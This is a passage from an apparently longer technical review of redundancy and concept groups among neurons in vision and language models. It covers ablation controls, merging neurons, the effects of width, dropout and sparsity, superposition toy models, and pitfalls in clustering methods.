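Neurons in a cluster often activated together more than neurons in random groups did, but removing a cluster usually caused damage that was more even across classes. The clusters seem to respond to shared visual features without being devoted to particular classes. Removing a group labelled "dog face" should hurt performance on dogs more than on trucks, so uneven damage would be a natural thing to check for.

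These comparisons don't show whether a cluster contains copies. Suppose a layer has 20 functions, with five identical neurons for each. Removing all five neurons for one function eliminates it, while removing five random neurons will almost always leave every function with at least one copy. Removing the cluster would therefore do more damage, but so would removing a cluster of five different neurons that the network needs together. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy can't be the only explanation for their results, partly because clusters based on activations, which should capture more copies, were not reliably more important or coherent than those based on weights. They also compared regularised and unregularised networks.

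More random groups and closer matching would make the control stronger. With 19 random groups, a cluster has a 5 per cent probability of beating them all by chance, so a test of a single cluster needs many more. Matching on size and layer may also be too loose, because a random group can include neurons that are hardly ever active. Gong and colleagues matched more strictly in their search for backup heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the three main heads in damage to the task, change in the model's output, and depth. When they removed these sets instead, the probability of ranking a known backup above another head fell from 0.94 to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore depend on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is disrupted. NeurFlow's masking tests used random neurons without this kind of matching.

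### Merging neurons

Merging neuron A into neuron B means deleting A and adding c times its outgoing weights to B's. This has the same effect on the next layer's weighted sums as replacing A's activation with c times B's, so merging is a permanent version of the replacement test. If the network isn't retrained afterwards, merging is a strict test of interchangeability, because B has to perform both neurons' functions without further adjustment.

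Exact copies can be merged without error. For neurons that are merely similar, *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* derives a limit on the error. If neuron j has outgoing weight aⱼ, and its incoming weights Wⱼ differ from those of neuron i, merging j into i changes the next sum z by an amount whose average square is at most

aⱼ² · ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖² · E‖X‖²,

where X is the input to the layer. The last factor is the same for every pair. The method therefore needs no data: it finds the pair for which the product of the first two factors is smallest, merges it, updates the weights and repeats.

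Before comparing neurons, Srinivas and Babu scale each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and multiply its outgoing weights by the original length, which leaves the output of a ReLU network unchanged. Without this step, two neurons that detect the same pattern at different strengths would look different.

They tested the method on a digit classifier with 500 neurons in its largest layer and an accuracy of 99.06 per cent:

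| Neurons removed | Accuracy after merging | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98.98% | 97.81% |
| 400 | 98.47% | 92.07% |
| 440 | 97.99% | 89.25% |
| 470 | 94.18% | 69.82% |

The network could lose 300 neurons at random and still classify almost 98 per cent of the digits correctly, so up to that point merging could do little better than random removal. The difference after removing 400 is more informative because it shows that the remaining 100 neurons can largely make up for the loss of the others, but only if the method chooses them well and adjusts their weights.

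Merging could remove a much smaller share of neurons from CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, than from the digit classifier with little loss of accuracy. Merging away 700 of the 4,096 neurons in CaffeNet's first fully connected layer, about a sixth, reduced its accuracy from 57.84 to 57.68 per cent. Removing 1,400 reduced it to 56.08 per cent, and removing 2,800 to 48.16 per cent.

Two neurons can be merged successfully without being alike, because the error limit is also small when aⱼ is close to zero. In that case, neuron j could be merged into almost any other neuron. A simple check is to delete the same neurons without adding their outgoing weights to the others. When Srinivas and Babu left out this addition in a spam classifier with 20 hidden neurons, the method broke down completely. The removed neurons had evidently been contributing something that the remaining neurons could supply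 once they had the added weights.

Neurons with different incoming weights can still be interchangeable. If the previous layer contains two copies of an edge detector, one neuron may read from the first copy and another from the second. Their activations are then identical, even though they have no incoming weights in common. Replacing one neuron's activations with the other's would reveal this overlap, which comparing their weights would miss.

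Later methods make merging easier by altering the weights first. *RED* (Yvinec, Cord and colleagues, 2021) maps similar weight values to the same value, which increases the number of identical neurons, and then merges redundant ones. *RED++* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2021) extends this work and reports results on ResNets, MobileNets and EfficientNets. The small error this mapping introduces is acceptable in compression, where the goal is a faster network. But the mapping also creates some of the duplicates, so the number of neurons removed overstates how many exact copies training produced.

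### Unnatural activations

Ablation is meant to show how a network behaves without a neuron's information, but setting the neuron's activation to zero may supply false information instead. Suppose a neuron in a language model has an activation of 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, so that 4 is neutral. Zero is well below the neuron's normal range and may affect later layers as very strong evidence that the statement is false. If the statement is false, ablating the neuron would then strengthen the model's correct answer.

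*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) expresses this as a dose. On its scale, 1 is the neuron's normal activation, 0 is the midpoint between its activations on the two kinds of statement, and −1 is its activation on the opposite statement. In the example, setting the activation to zero gives a true statement a dose of −4 and a false one a dose of +4. Setting it to the average over all statements is close to neutral overall, but the dose still varies from one pair of statements to the next. If a neuron's activations on the two statements are nearly the same, setting it even slightly away from their midpoint gives a large dose.

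Replacing a neuron with another member of its group largely avoids this problem, since a well-fitted copy usually stays within the neuron's normal range. The combination of activations can still be unusual, for example if two neurons that are normally never active together both become active.

### Later layers that compensate

When researchers remove part of a language model, later parts often change in a way that offsets the loss. This self-repair can make a unique neuron look redundant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of it isn't a reaction to damage. They studied how four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. Many later components opposed these core neurons even in the intact model.

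Suppose a core neuron adds 3 to the right answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1. Removing the core neuron eliminates both the 3 and the subtraction it triggered, so the output falls by only 2. The output would fall by the same amount if another neuron had replaced a third of the core neuron's work, but this example involves no copy or backup.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components that the core neurons could influence. The contributions of 68 of them changed reliably and roughly linearly as the core signal weakened and reversed. Of these, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. In Gemma-2-9B, one opposing neuron went from lowering the margin for the right answer by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 when the intervention was strong enough. A linear response is hard to reconcile with a backup that switches on only after a failure. The researchers used a single task and selected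 components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of opposing components may differ elsewhere.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern between whole layers. In five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. In Llama 3.1 8B, this correction grew when they amplified the previous layer's contribution and shrank when they reduced it. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer could even add something in the same direction, partly replacing it. They caution that such an extreme change puts the model in a state it never normally encounters. GPT-2 and the Phi models showed no such pattern between neighbouring layers, so results on compensation may not carry over from one family to another.

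A model may also compensate for some removals but not others. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which studied models that make predictions from tables of data, reports that removing a layer sometimes caused a large immediate drop in performance that later layers repaired, but that one model, TabPFN 2.5, typically didn't recover from the loss of an early layer. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four language models use to represent whether something is alive, then repeated the original search on what was left. It found no strong, compact replacement in any of them, although the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

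Measuring the change in the next layer as well as in the final output helps distinguish a copy from compensation by later layers. If one neuron is a good copy of another, replacing one with the other leaves the next layer's input almost unchanged. If the next layer changes a lot but the final output doesn't, the neurons are different and later layers are compensating for the difference.

### Effects on rare inputs

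A neuron may matter only for a few inputs. Hod and colleagues measure the damage for each class, which reveals losses that don't show up in average accuracy, but this doesn't help if the neuron matters only for unusual pictures within a class. If a neuron matters for one input in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the effect.

The replacement test can be used to search for these cases. Recording two neurons' activations over a large dataset takes much less compute than repeating every intervention on it, so one can record the activations first and then make the replacement on the inputs where they differ most after rescaling. For two "dog face" neurons, these inputs might be pictures of a single breed, or pictures of cars.

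## Training networks with more and less redundancy

Replacing one "dog face" neuron with another can show whether a trained network needs both, but not whether they were grouped together because the network had more neurons than it needed. Testing this would require training networks that differ in redundancy and as little else as possible, grouping each network's neurons with the same method, and comparing the groups. Groups that are mostly copies should break up as redundancy falls, while groups that are mostly specialists should remain.

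No published study appears to vary redundancy and then score concept groups made after training. Several experiments come close, and they show which changes in training alter redundancy and what else those changes alter.

### Width

Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers and small fully connected networks at widths from a quarter to four times the normal width. To measure prunability, they counted how many randomly chosen units they could switch off before a fifth of the network's answers changed. To measure activation redundancy, they used PCA to count how many of a layer's units were not needed to preserve 95 per cent of the variance.

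The gain, g, is the average factor by which the number of redundant or prunable units grows when the network's width doubles. If g is 2, the share of such units stays the same. The gain was above 2 for both kinds of unit in nearly every experiment. The exceptions were redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet56s trained on random labels. In the two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet18 and Inception-v3, the number of prunable units grew much faster than the network, but the number of redundant units grew at about the same rate as the network. Widening an ImageNet classifier may therefore barely change the share of its neurons that are redundant.

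Most of the added neurons can be non-redundant even when the gain is well above 2. Suppose 20 of a layer's 100 neurons are redundant and the gain is 2.5. After the layer doubles in width, 50 of its 200 neurons are redundant, so 70 of the 100 added neurons are not. Casper and colleagues found that the number of non-redundant units also increased with width in every network.

They argue that an untrained network would have a gain of 2, so any higher gain would come from training. This baseline is doubtful for redundancy. Linear neurons that all read the same ten inputs can vary in at most ten independent ways, so 22 neurons are redundant in a layer of 32 and 54 in a layer of 64, a gain of about 2.5 without training. ReLUs allow more independent variation, but it is still limited if the measure ignores the last 5 per cent of the variance. Measuring untrained networks of each width would give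 a safer baseline.

The two counts also use different units in convolutional layers. A unit is a whole channel for redundancy but a single position in a channel's activation map for prunability, so the results don't directly show how many channels a network could lose.

Redundancy can depend on a network's starting weights as well as its width. Casper and colleagues compared three standard schemes for choosing an AlexNet's random starting weights. The schemes differ mainly in how large the weights tend to be. As the networks got wider, some schemes led to more prunable units and others to more redundant ones. In small networks with 10,000 inputs, the smallest starting weights produced the most redundancy, but with 10 inputs the choice made little difference. Learning rate and batch size had no visible effect.

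Redundant units also more than doubled in networks trained to memorize random labels. A set of dog detectors would not help such a network predict its labels, which have nothing to do with dogs. Activation redundancy can therefore grow even when the labels don't correspond to meaningful categories.

Widening a network can mean widening one layer or several. When Casper and colleagues widened a single layer of Inception-v3, redundancy changed only in that layer. Doimo and colleagues found clones in a last hidden layer of constant width after widening the layers before it. Researchers could therefore widen the layer whose neurons they group, the rest of the network, or both, and might get different results. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) describes how to separate width from parameter count by widening the layers but leaving out enough connections to keep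 the number of weights the same.

Changing a network's width can change what it learns as well as how redundant it is. In an artificial task, Duzgun and colleagues found that wide networks learned every signal in the data, while narrow ones started to respond to some signals and then lost them during training. If a wide network has more concept groups than a narrow one, some of the extra groups may represent concepts that the narrow network never learned.

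### What wider layers detect

Casper and colleagues also tested whether wide networks are harder to interpret. They generated images that strongly activate each of eight neurons per layer and measured how much neighbouring pixels differed. They took smoother images as a sign of better interpretability.

They found no significant difference in smoothness between images from the narrowest and widest ResNet18 in the first three of four blocks. In the last block, the narrow network's images were about 12 per cent smoother. They also compared Inception-v3 at a quarter of its normal width with the normal-width network. The narrow network had significantly smoother images in four of twelve layers, and the normal-width network did in two. They conclude that there is no consistent trend. The narrow networks did have smoother images in the last three layers of Inception-v3 and the last block of ResNet18,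 but smoothness is a weak proxy for how easy an image is to interpret. A sharp picture of fur is easy to name even though it varies a lot from pixel to pixel, while a smooth grey blur may show nothing recognisable.

In a later experiment with human participants, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found only small differences between vision models in how interpretable their average neuron was. Neither experiment examined groups of neurons, which could change a lot even if the average neuron stayed equally easy to understand.

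Network dissection comes closer to measuring concepts. It uses pictures in which people have labelled the objects, parts, textures and colours pixel by pixel. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the areas where it is highly active overlap enough with the areas labelled with that concept. *Network Dissection* (2017) widened the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet from 256 neurons to 768 and trained the network to recognise scenes. Its accuracy was within about half a percentage point of the standard network's, but the wide layer had many more detectors, covering many more distinct concepts. Width wasn't the only difference, because the wide network also lacked AlexNet's fully connected layers.

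The longer *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) extends the experiment to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons. The number of distinct concepts was not significantly higher than at 768, so most of the extra neurons must either repeat a concept the layer already detects or match none of the labelled ones. This suggests that widening a layer first adds new concepts and only later adds repeats, although a longer list of labels might reveal further distinctions.

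Another experiment in that paper shows that the number of concepts a layer detects can change while its activation redundancy stays the same. The researchers rotated the activations of the 256 neurons, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network computes the same output as before. A rotation does not change the variances that PCA finds, so the layer was equally redundant by that measure, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent.

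### Dropout and sparsity

Dreyer and colleagues trained four networks on 26 ImageNet classes, keeping each architecture the same with and without dropout that switched off 40 per cent of neurons at a time. One of the networks used batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations during training. In a separate experiment, they added a sparsity penalty, which discourages large activations. For the last hidden layer, they computed the concept redundancy score and a clarity score, which is the average similarity between the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly. Each cell below gives the score in per cent, first without dropout or the sparsity penalty and then with it.

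| Network | Change | Clarity | Concept redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Dropout | 41.8 → 47.1 | 81.6 → 85.1 |
| VGG-13, batch normalization | Dropout | 35.5 → 39.6 | 79.1 → 81.6 |
| ResNet34 | Dropout | 45.0 → 44.0 | 84.3 → 83.4 |
| ResNet50 | Dropout | 47.1 → 47.9 | 88.9 → 89.6 |
| VGG-13 | Sparsity penalty | 41.8 → 52.1 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13, batch normalization | Sparsity penalty | 35.6 → 48.0 | 79.1 → 82.8 |
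| ResNet34 | Sparsity penalty | 45.0 → 60.2 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| ResNet50 | Sparsity penalty | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.1 → 70.7 |

Dropout made the neurons of both VGG networks clearer and more redundant, but had little effect on the ResNets. For example, one neuron in the VGG-13 trained without dropout responded to both sunsets and feathers, while the most similar neuron in the version trained with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers. The sparsity penalty made neurons clearer in all four networks but greatly reduced redundancy in three, so neurons can become clearer whether redundancy rises or falls.

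The redundancy score is hard to interpret without the clarity score, because it compares averages over many pictures. Suppose each neuron has n pictures, with an average similarity of c between pictures of the same neuron and r between pictures of two different neurons. If all the picture vectors have the same length, the similarity of the two averages is

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·c).

Dreyer and colleagues used 50 pictures per neuron here. If two neurons have no concept and their pictures are random, r equals c. With r = c = 0.1, the formula gives 0.85, about as high as most scores in the table. Averaging removes what is particular to each picture, so two neurons with no clear concept look like near-copies.

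Vagueness may partly explain why redundancy was higher when the researchers made the task easier. A ResNet34 that only had to tell animals from objects had a redundancy score of 95.0 per cent and a clarity of 37.4 per cent, compared with 83.6 and 44.3 per cent for one that distinguished all 26 classes. Vagueness can't explain the rise in redundancy in the VGGs with dropout, because their clarity rose too. By the formula, both can rise together only if the pictures of neighbouring neurons really become more alike.

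The large drops under the sparsity penalty may also have another explanation. Dreyer and colleagues excluded neurons that contributed almost nothing to any prediction, so if the penalty silenced many neurons, the score may have fallen only because fewer were left to compare.

Redundancy also fell between about 40 and 400 passes through the training data, from 85.3 to 82.4 per cent in the ResNet34 and from 82.0 to 76.7 per cent in the VGG-13 with batch normalization. These changes are about as large as the effect of dropout in the VGGs, so researchers who stop training one network earlier than another could mistake the effect of training time for an effect of dropout.

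Results conflict on whether dropout creates copies of neurons. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) reports that dropout causes the incoming weights of different neurons to align, which would produce copies and make a wide layer behave like a narrower one. But *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) describes a model with two hidden neurons and noisy labels in which dropout makes the neurons less correlated. They become correlated by fitting the same noise, and dropout weakens this effect by sometimes training each neuron alone. Whether dropout increases redundancy may therefore depend on what the neurons would have in common without it.

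Dropout can also reduce the number of features a network represents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that, in small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons, stronger dropout cut the effective number of features by up to half, most sharply in the narrowest networks. The paper suggests that each feature then occupies several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. Dropout may also affect which kinds of concepts a network represents. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* found that an AlexNet trained without dropout had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than one trained with it.

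*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) grouped neurons by the connections between them and scored the groups in networks trained with and without dropout. The groups were more clearly separated in the networks trained with dropout, and the two sets of scores had almost no overlap. Dropout can therefore substantially change at least one kind of grouping. However, strongly connected neurons do not necessarily share a concept, so the result may not apply to concept groups.

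### An argument from regularisation

Hod and colleagues had a second reason to think their clusters were more than sets of duplicate neurons. In an appendix, they compared VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 using dropout and a penalty on large weights to VGGs trained with neither. They expected the unregularised networks to have less redundancy, but reported that those networks' clusters were more important and more coherent by many measures.

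The appendix appears to contain a copying error that undermines this argument. One table shows the effect of removing clusters, and another shows how clusters responded to images optimized to activate them. The regularised networks have different results in the two tables, as one would expect, but the unregularised networks have the same sixteen results and standard errors in both.

The results repeated in both tables probably belong in the image table. Their standard errors range from 0.003 to 0.015. For the regularised networks, standard errors range from 0.004 to 0.012 in the image table and from 0.021 to 0.066 in the removal table. If the removal table is the wrong one, the appendix has no removal results for the unregularised networks, and nothing supports the claim that their clusters were more important.

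The image results would then suggest the opposite. The table shows how strongly one image could activate a whole cluster, where 1 means no more strongly than a random group.

| How the clusters were made | Regularised | Unregularised |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated activations, whole network | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Correlated activations, layer by layer | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| Connection weights, whole network | 0.87 | 1.03 |
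| Connection weights, layer by layer | 1.01 | 0.99 |

A score of 1.38 means that the image activated a typical cluster about 2.2 times as strongly as a random group, while 1.05 means only about 10 per cent more strongly. Only clusters based on correlated activations had this advantage, and it almost disappeared without regularisation. One would expect both results if copies accounted for much of the coherence, since clustering by activations should find copies most readily.

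Hod and colleagues' comparison isn't proof, because regularisation changes more than redundancy and they did not measure redundancy in either set of networks. Other studies disagree about how much regularisation affects redundancy. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that clones appear only with the penalty on large weights. Casper and colleagues found that dropout and the same penalty had only modest effects on PCA redundancy in AlexNets. Experiments that rely on regularisation to change redundancy therefore need to confirm the change with several measures.

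### Removing weights

Pruning is one possible way to reduce redundancy. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed a fifth of the weights of a ResNet-50, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. After each round, they used network dissection to count how many of 2,048 neurons in the last group of layers were interpretable. They repeated the procedure with three random starts.

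The numbers of interpretable neurons and distinct concepts held steady through eight rounds of pruning, which left 16.8 per cent of the weights. Both then declined gradually, starting at about the point where accuracy began to fall. Frankle and Bau describe the loss as slight until more than 90 per cent of the weights were gone. Pruning also didn't make the network more interpretable.

Removing weights provides information about over-parameterisation but little about duplicate neurons, because it leaves every neuron in place. Suppose two neurons both have the incoming weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.05 and 0.02. Removing the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes leaves both neurons with 0.9 and −0.7, so they are still duplicates. Retraining could make them diverge, but nothing in the procedure specifically encourages that.

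After pruning removed 89 per cent of the weights, nearly 80 per cent of the neurons that had been interpretable still were, and about 70 per cent of these still detected the same concept. Only about 56 per cent of the original detectors therefore kept their concept, although the total number of detectors barely changed. Grouping the pruned network's neurons by concept could produce about as many groups as in the original network, but with quite different members. Frankle and Bau note that removing whole neurons might produce different results.

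### Forcing neurons to share a concept

*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the missing study. Its method divides each layer's neurons into equal groups before training. A term in the training objective penalizes neurons in the same group for being active in different parts of an image. This penalty is roughly 1 minus the overlap of their active regions, so it is zero when the regions coincide. A second term encourages each neuron to respond to a single compact region, and a third concentrates the weights in a few important groups.

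The method was tested on pictures of squares, circles and triangles in red, blue or green. This gives 15 possible concepts: three shapes, three colours and nine combinations. The network's only task was to detect whether a picture contained a square. With the method, neurons in its second layer detected 14 of the 15 concepts, compared with 10 when training used an ordinary penalty on large weights. When the task was instead to identify the exact combination of shapes and colours, the network learned the concepts well with either kind of training.

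Forcing neurons to overlap didn't reduce the variety of concepts, and the full method increased it. But the 14 concepts came from using all three terms together, so overlap within groups may not be the reason for the increase. Varshneya and colleagues also fixed the groups in advance and scored neurons one at a time, so the experiment can't show whether a method applied after training would find the right groups. Their networks would be a good test for such a method because the intended groups are known.

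### An experiment that would test the groups

VGG-13 would suit a direct test because dropout raised its concept redundancy and a sparsity penalty lowered it. A researcher would need to train 50 networks to cover five widths, from a quarter to four times normal, with and without dropout, using five random starts for each combination. All of them should use the same training pictures, because the amount of data may also affect how neurons cluster. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) finds that, in the simple networks it studies, neurons align into a few clusters early in training when data are plentiful, but may remain in many clusters when data are scarce.

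The researcher would then:

1. Compare the networks at the same accuracy, using copies saved during training, and again at the end of training. Both comparisons are necessary because matching accuracy can make training times unequal.
2. Measure redundancy in each network with PCA, regression, concept similarity, random ablation and the replacement test, and apply the activation measures to untrained networks of each width.
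3. Take equal-sized samples of neurons from each layer and group them with two methods, one that compares each neuron's strongest pictures and allows one group per neuron, and NeurFlow, with which Cao and colleagues allow several.
4. Score each group by how well people can spot an intruder from the same layer, and by how much the output changes when one member replaces another. Matched random groups would go through the same tests.

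The possible explanations for a group predict different results:

| What the groups mostly are | As redundancy rises | When one member replaces another |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Groups grow; in the least redundant networks, most neurons are alone | Little damage, far less than in random groups |
| Specialists on one topic | Groups stay about the same size | Clear damage, mainly to fine distinctions such as breeds |
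| Polysemantic neurons with one shared concept | Neurons belong to fewer groups each | Damage also on pictures unrelated to the group's name |
| Products of the clustering method | No consistent change | As much damage as in random groups |

Different groups in one network may fit different rows, so the results should include the spread across groups as well as the average. Comparisons between networks of the same width but different measured redundancy are the most informative, because width also changes which concepts a network learns. If dropout doesn't change redundancy, and it seemingly didn't in the ResNets, pairs that differ only in dropout can't test the hypotheses. Varying the starting weights or adding a sparsity penalty might work better. The independent cases in this experiment are the 50 networks, because even thousands of neurons from one network can't show how much the results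 vary between random starts.

For the human part, a result on single neurons suggests testing many groups with few judgements on each, rather than a few groups thoroughly. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) simulated smaller versions of a study of 80 neurons. Estimates of the model's overall score approached the full result faster when the researchers added neurons than when they added pictures and trials for each neuron.

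A researcher could start with two checks that need no new training. The first is to add an exact copy of every neuron in a layer and halve the outgoing weights of both. The network's output stays the same, and a sound grouping method should group each neuron with its copy. The second is to apply the random rotation from the network dissection experiment. If a method finds equally convincing groups after the rotation, those groups don't depend on the concepts that the original neurons had learned.

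## What neuron groups look like when the assumption fails

Someone judging a concept grouping usually has one trained network and can't train many more. But if the neurons in a layer don't share concepts, or share them without doing the same job, there should be signs of it in the groups and in how the network behaves after ablation. Researchers have observed some of these signs, but others are only predictions from small artificial networks or from arithmetic.

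### When neurons have nothing in common

If no two neurons in a layer have similar concepts, a method with a similarity threshold will leave most of them ungrouped. K-means will group them anyway. With 512 neurons and 100 clusters, the average cluster has about five neurons, however different they are.

In two layers of the land-cover network that Bai and colleagues studied, at least half of the neurons had no partner, and many of these probably represented no clear concept.

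*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SIEVE, that includes a simple filter for such neurons. SIEVE divides the activation that a neuron exceeds on only 1 per cent of pictures by its median activation. A high ratio means the neuron responds strongly to a few pictures and weakly to most others. SIEVE doesn't label neurons with a low ratio, because the pictures that activate them most tend to have no consistent theme. Applying this filter before grouping would help separate neurons with a unique concept from neurons with none.

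Groups without real overlap should also be unstable. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons whose similarities all vary around the same average, and a method links two neurons when their similarity exceeds a threshold, then groups all neurons connected by a chain of links. If one pair in a thousand exceeds the threshold, about 60 per cent of the neurons stay alone and the rest form small groups. If four pairs in a thousand exceed it, about 80 per cent of the neurons form a single group. When similarities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, lowering the threshold by only 0.04 causes this change. Such a small shift wouldn't affect near-copies, because their similarities lie far above the rest.

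This calculation assumes the links are independent, but real similarities are not. If A resembles B and B resembles C, then A usually resembles C somewhat too. The exact percentages will therefore differ in a real layer, but a user can easily test for the effect by repeating the grouping at several thresholds.

K-means starts from random positions, so the equivalent test is to run it with, say, 20 different seeds and count how often each pair of neurons ends up in the same group. Even vectors without any real groups will produce some stable pairs, so the count needs a baseline. One option is to shuffle each coordinate of the concept vectors across neurons and cluster the result in the same way. Some algorithms have no random step and return identical groups every time, whether or not the groups are real. For those, the user can vary the pictures that define the concepts.

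### Too few neurons: the toy model

A shortage of neurons affects groups differently, because it makes features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues show how this happens in a toy model, using artificial data so that they know the true features.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent (0) with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

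h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of biases. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second rises when two directions overlap, because each feature then disturbs the reconstruction of the other. In this linear version, the increase from overlap always cancels the decrease from representing an extra feature. The network therefore stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest.

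The ReLU corrects some of the errors that overlap causes. When one feature is active, an inactive feature whose direction points away from it gets a negative value, which the ReLU correctly sets to zero. This kind of overlap causes errors only when both features are active, which is rare if S is high.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only two features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

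In the pentagon, each feature affects the readings of the others. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature has the value 1 and all directions have length 1, the five readings before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones but also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69.

The two numbers in h aren't like ordinary neurons, because one can rotate them without changing the output. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested a version with a ReLU in the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx), which makes each neuron's direction special. They gave it ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. For each level of rarity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

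| Probability that a feature is present | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | One feature each |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | Three have one feature each; the other two share three |
| 0.15 | Two have one feature each; the other three share five |
| 0.12 | One has a single feature; the other four share six |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | All five share eight features |
| 0.04 or less | Each of the ten features has a pair of neurons |

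The last row is a useful test case for grouping methods. Five neurons form ten pairs. If every feature has its own pair, each neuron responds to four features, and any two neurons share exactly one feature. The correct grouping is therefore ten pairs, with every neuron in four of them.

A method that gives each neuron one vector can't find these groups. If each neuron's vector is the average of four orthogonal concept vectors, any two neurons have a similarity of 0.25. A threshold above 0.25 leaves all five neurons ungrouped, and a lower one puts them all in a single group, so no threshold shows that the layer represents ten features.

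Elhage and colleagues doubt how far these neat arrangements apply to real networks. The hidden ReLU in this version does nothing useful, and the network learns to bypass it where possible, for example through large positive biases if the researchers allow them. The model does show that polysemantic neurons can be the best solution when features are rare and neurons are scarce.

### A neuron that bridges two groups

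Even one polysemantic neuron can distort a grouping. Suppose neuron A responds to cats, B to cars, and C equally to both, and a method represents each neuron by the average vector of the pictures that activate it. If the cat and car vectors are at right angles, A and B have a cosine similarity of 0. C's vector lies halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each, so its similarity to each is 0.71.

With a threshold of 0.7, C is similar enough to both A and B that a method that follows chains of links puts all three in one group, even though A and B have nothing in common. At a threshold of 0.72, the group splits into three single neurons. A user can look for such groups by checking the least similar pair in each one, and by removing each member in turn to see whether the others still belong together.

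An exact balance between two concepts is probably uncommon. If 60 per cent of C's pictures show cats and 40 per cent show cars, C has a similarity of 0.83 to A and 0.55 to B. C then joins the cat group, and the map doesn't show that it also responds to cars. This mistake is harder to notice than a bridge because the group looks reasonable.

Bridges can also form at higher thresholds, since vectors for different concepts are seldom at right angles. If the cat and car vectors have a similarity of r, C's similarity to each is

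√((1 + r)/2),

or 0.81 for r = 0.3. Describe-and-Dissect, which uses a threshold of 0.8, is less vulnerable because it averages the similarities between individual descriptions instead of comparing averaged vectors. If half of C's descriptions were about cats and half about cars, its average similarity to A would be (1 + 0.3)/2, or 0.65. C would then stay alone, which avoids a false group but hides both of its real connections.

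NeurFlow lets a neuron join several groups, so it could put neurons A and C in a cat group and B and C in a car group.

SIEVE also gives a neuron several labels, and it checks each one. It crops the neuron's 20 most activating pictures, clusters the crops, and chooses labels for each cluster from a fixed list. An image generator then makes new pictures for each label, and SIEVE measures how often they strongly activate the neuron. For neuron 162 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, the label "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, while "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26. A method without this check might have grouped the neuron with beard detectors.

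In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of about 86 per cent, compared with 45 to 58 per cent for earlier methods. The comparison favours SIEVE because SIEVE uses activation rates to reject labels, and Ji and colleagues then score the remaining labels by the same measure. Still, the earlier methods' low rates suggest that many groups contain neurons with the wrong label.

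Language models have at least as much need for methods that let a neuron belong to several groups. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) have a language model describe the texts that activate a neuron, break the description into separate conditions, and cluster those conditions. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 clusters per neuron in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B they tested, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

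These numbers depend on the method as well as the models. NeuronScope prompts the language model to keep every plausible cue in its first description, which may inflate the count. The final explanations for Llama's neurons also predicted activations less well than those for the other two models, so some of the extra clusters may not be real. If several clusters consist of the same word in different senses, the neuron may just respond to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* warns about this confusion. A user can test for it by leaving out texts that contain the word.

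### Why spare neurons don't guarantee clean groups

Lecomte et al. found that features can share a neuron by chance even when other neurons are free. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a longer account of the same work, explains how this happens.

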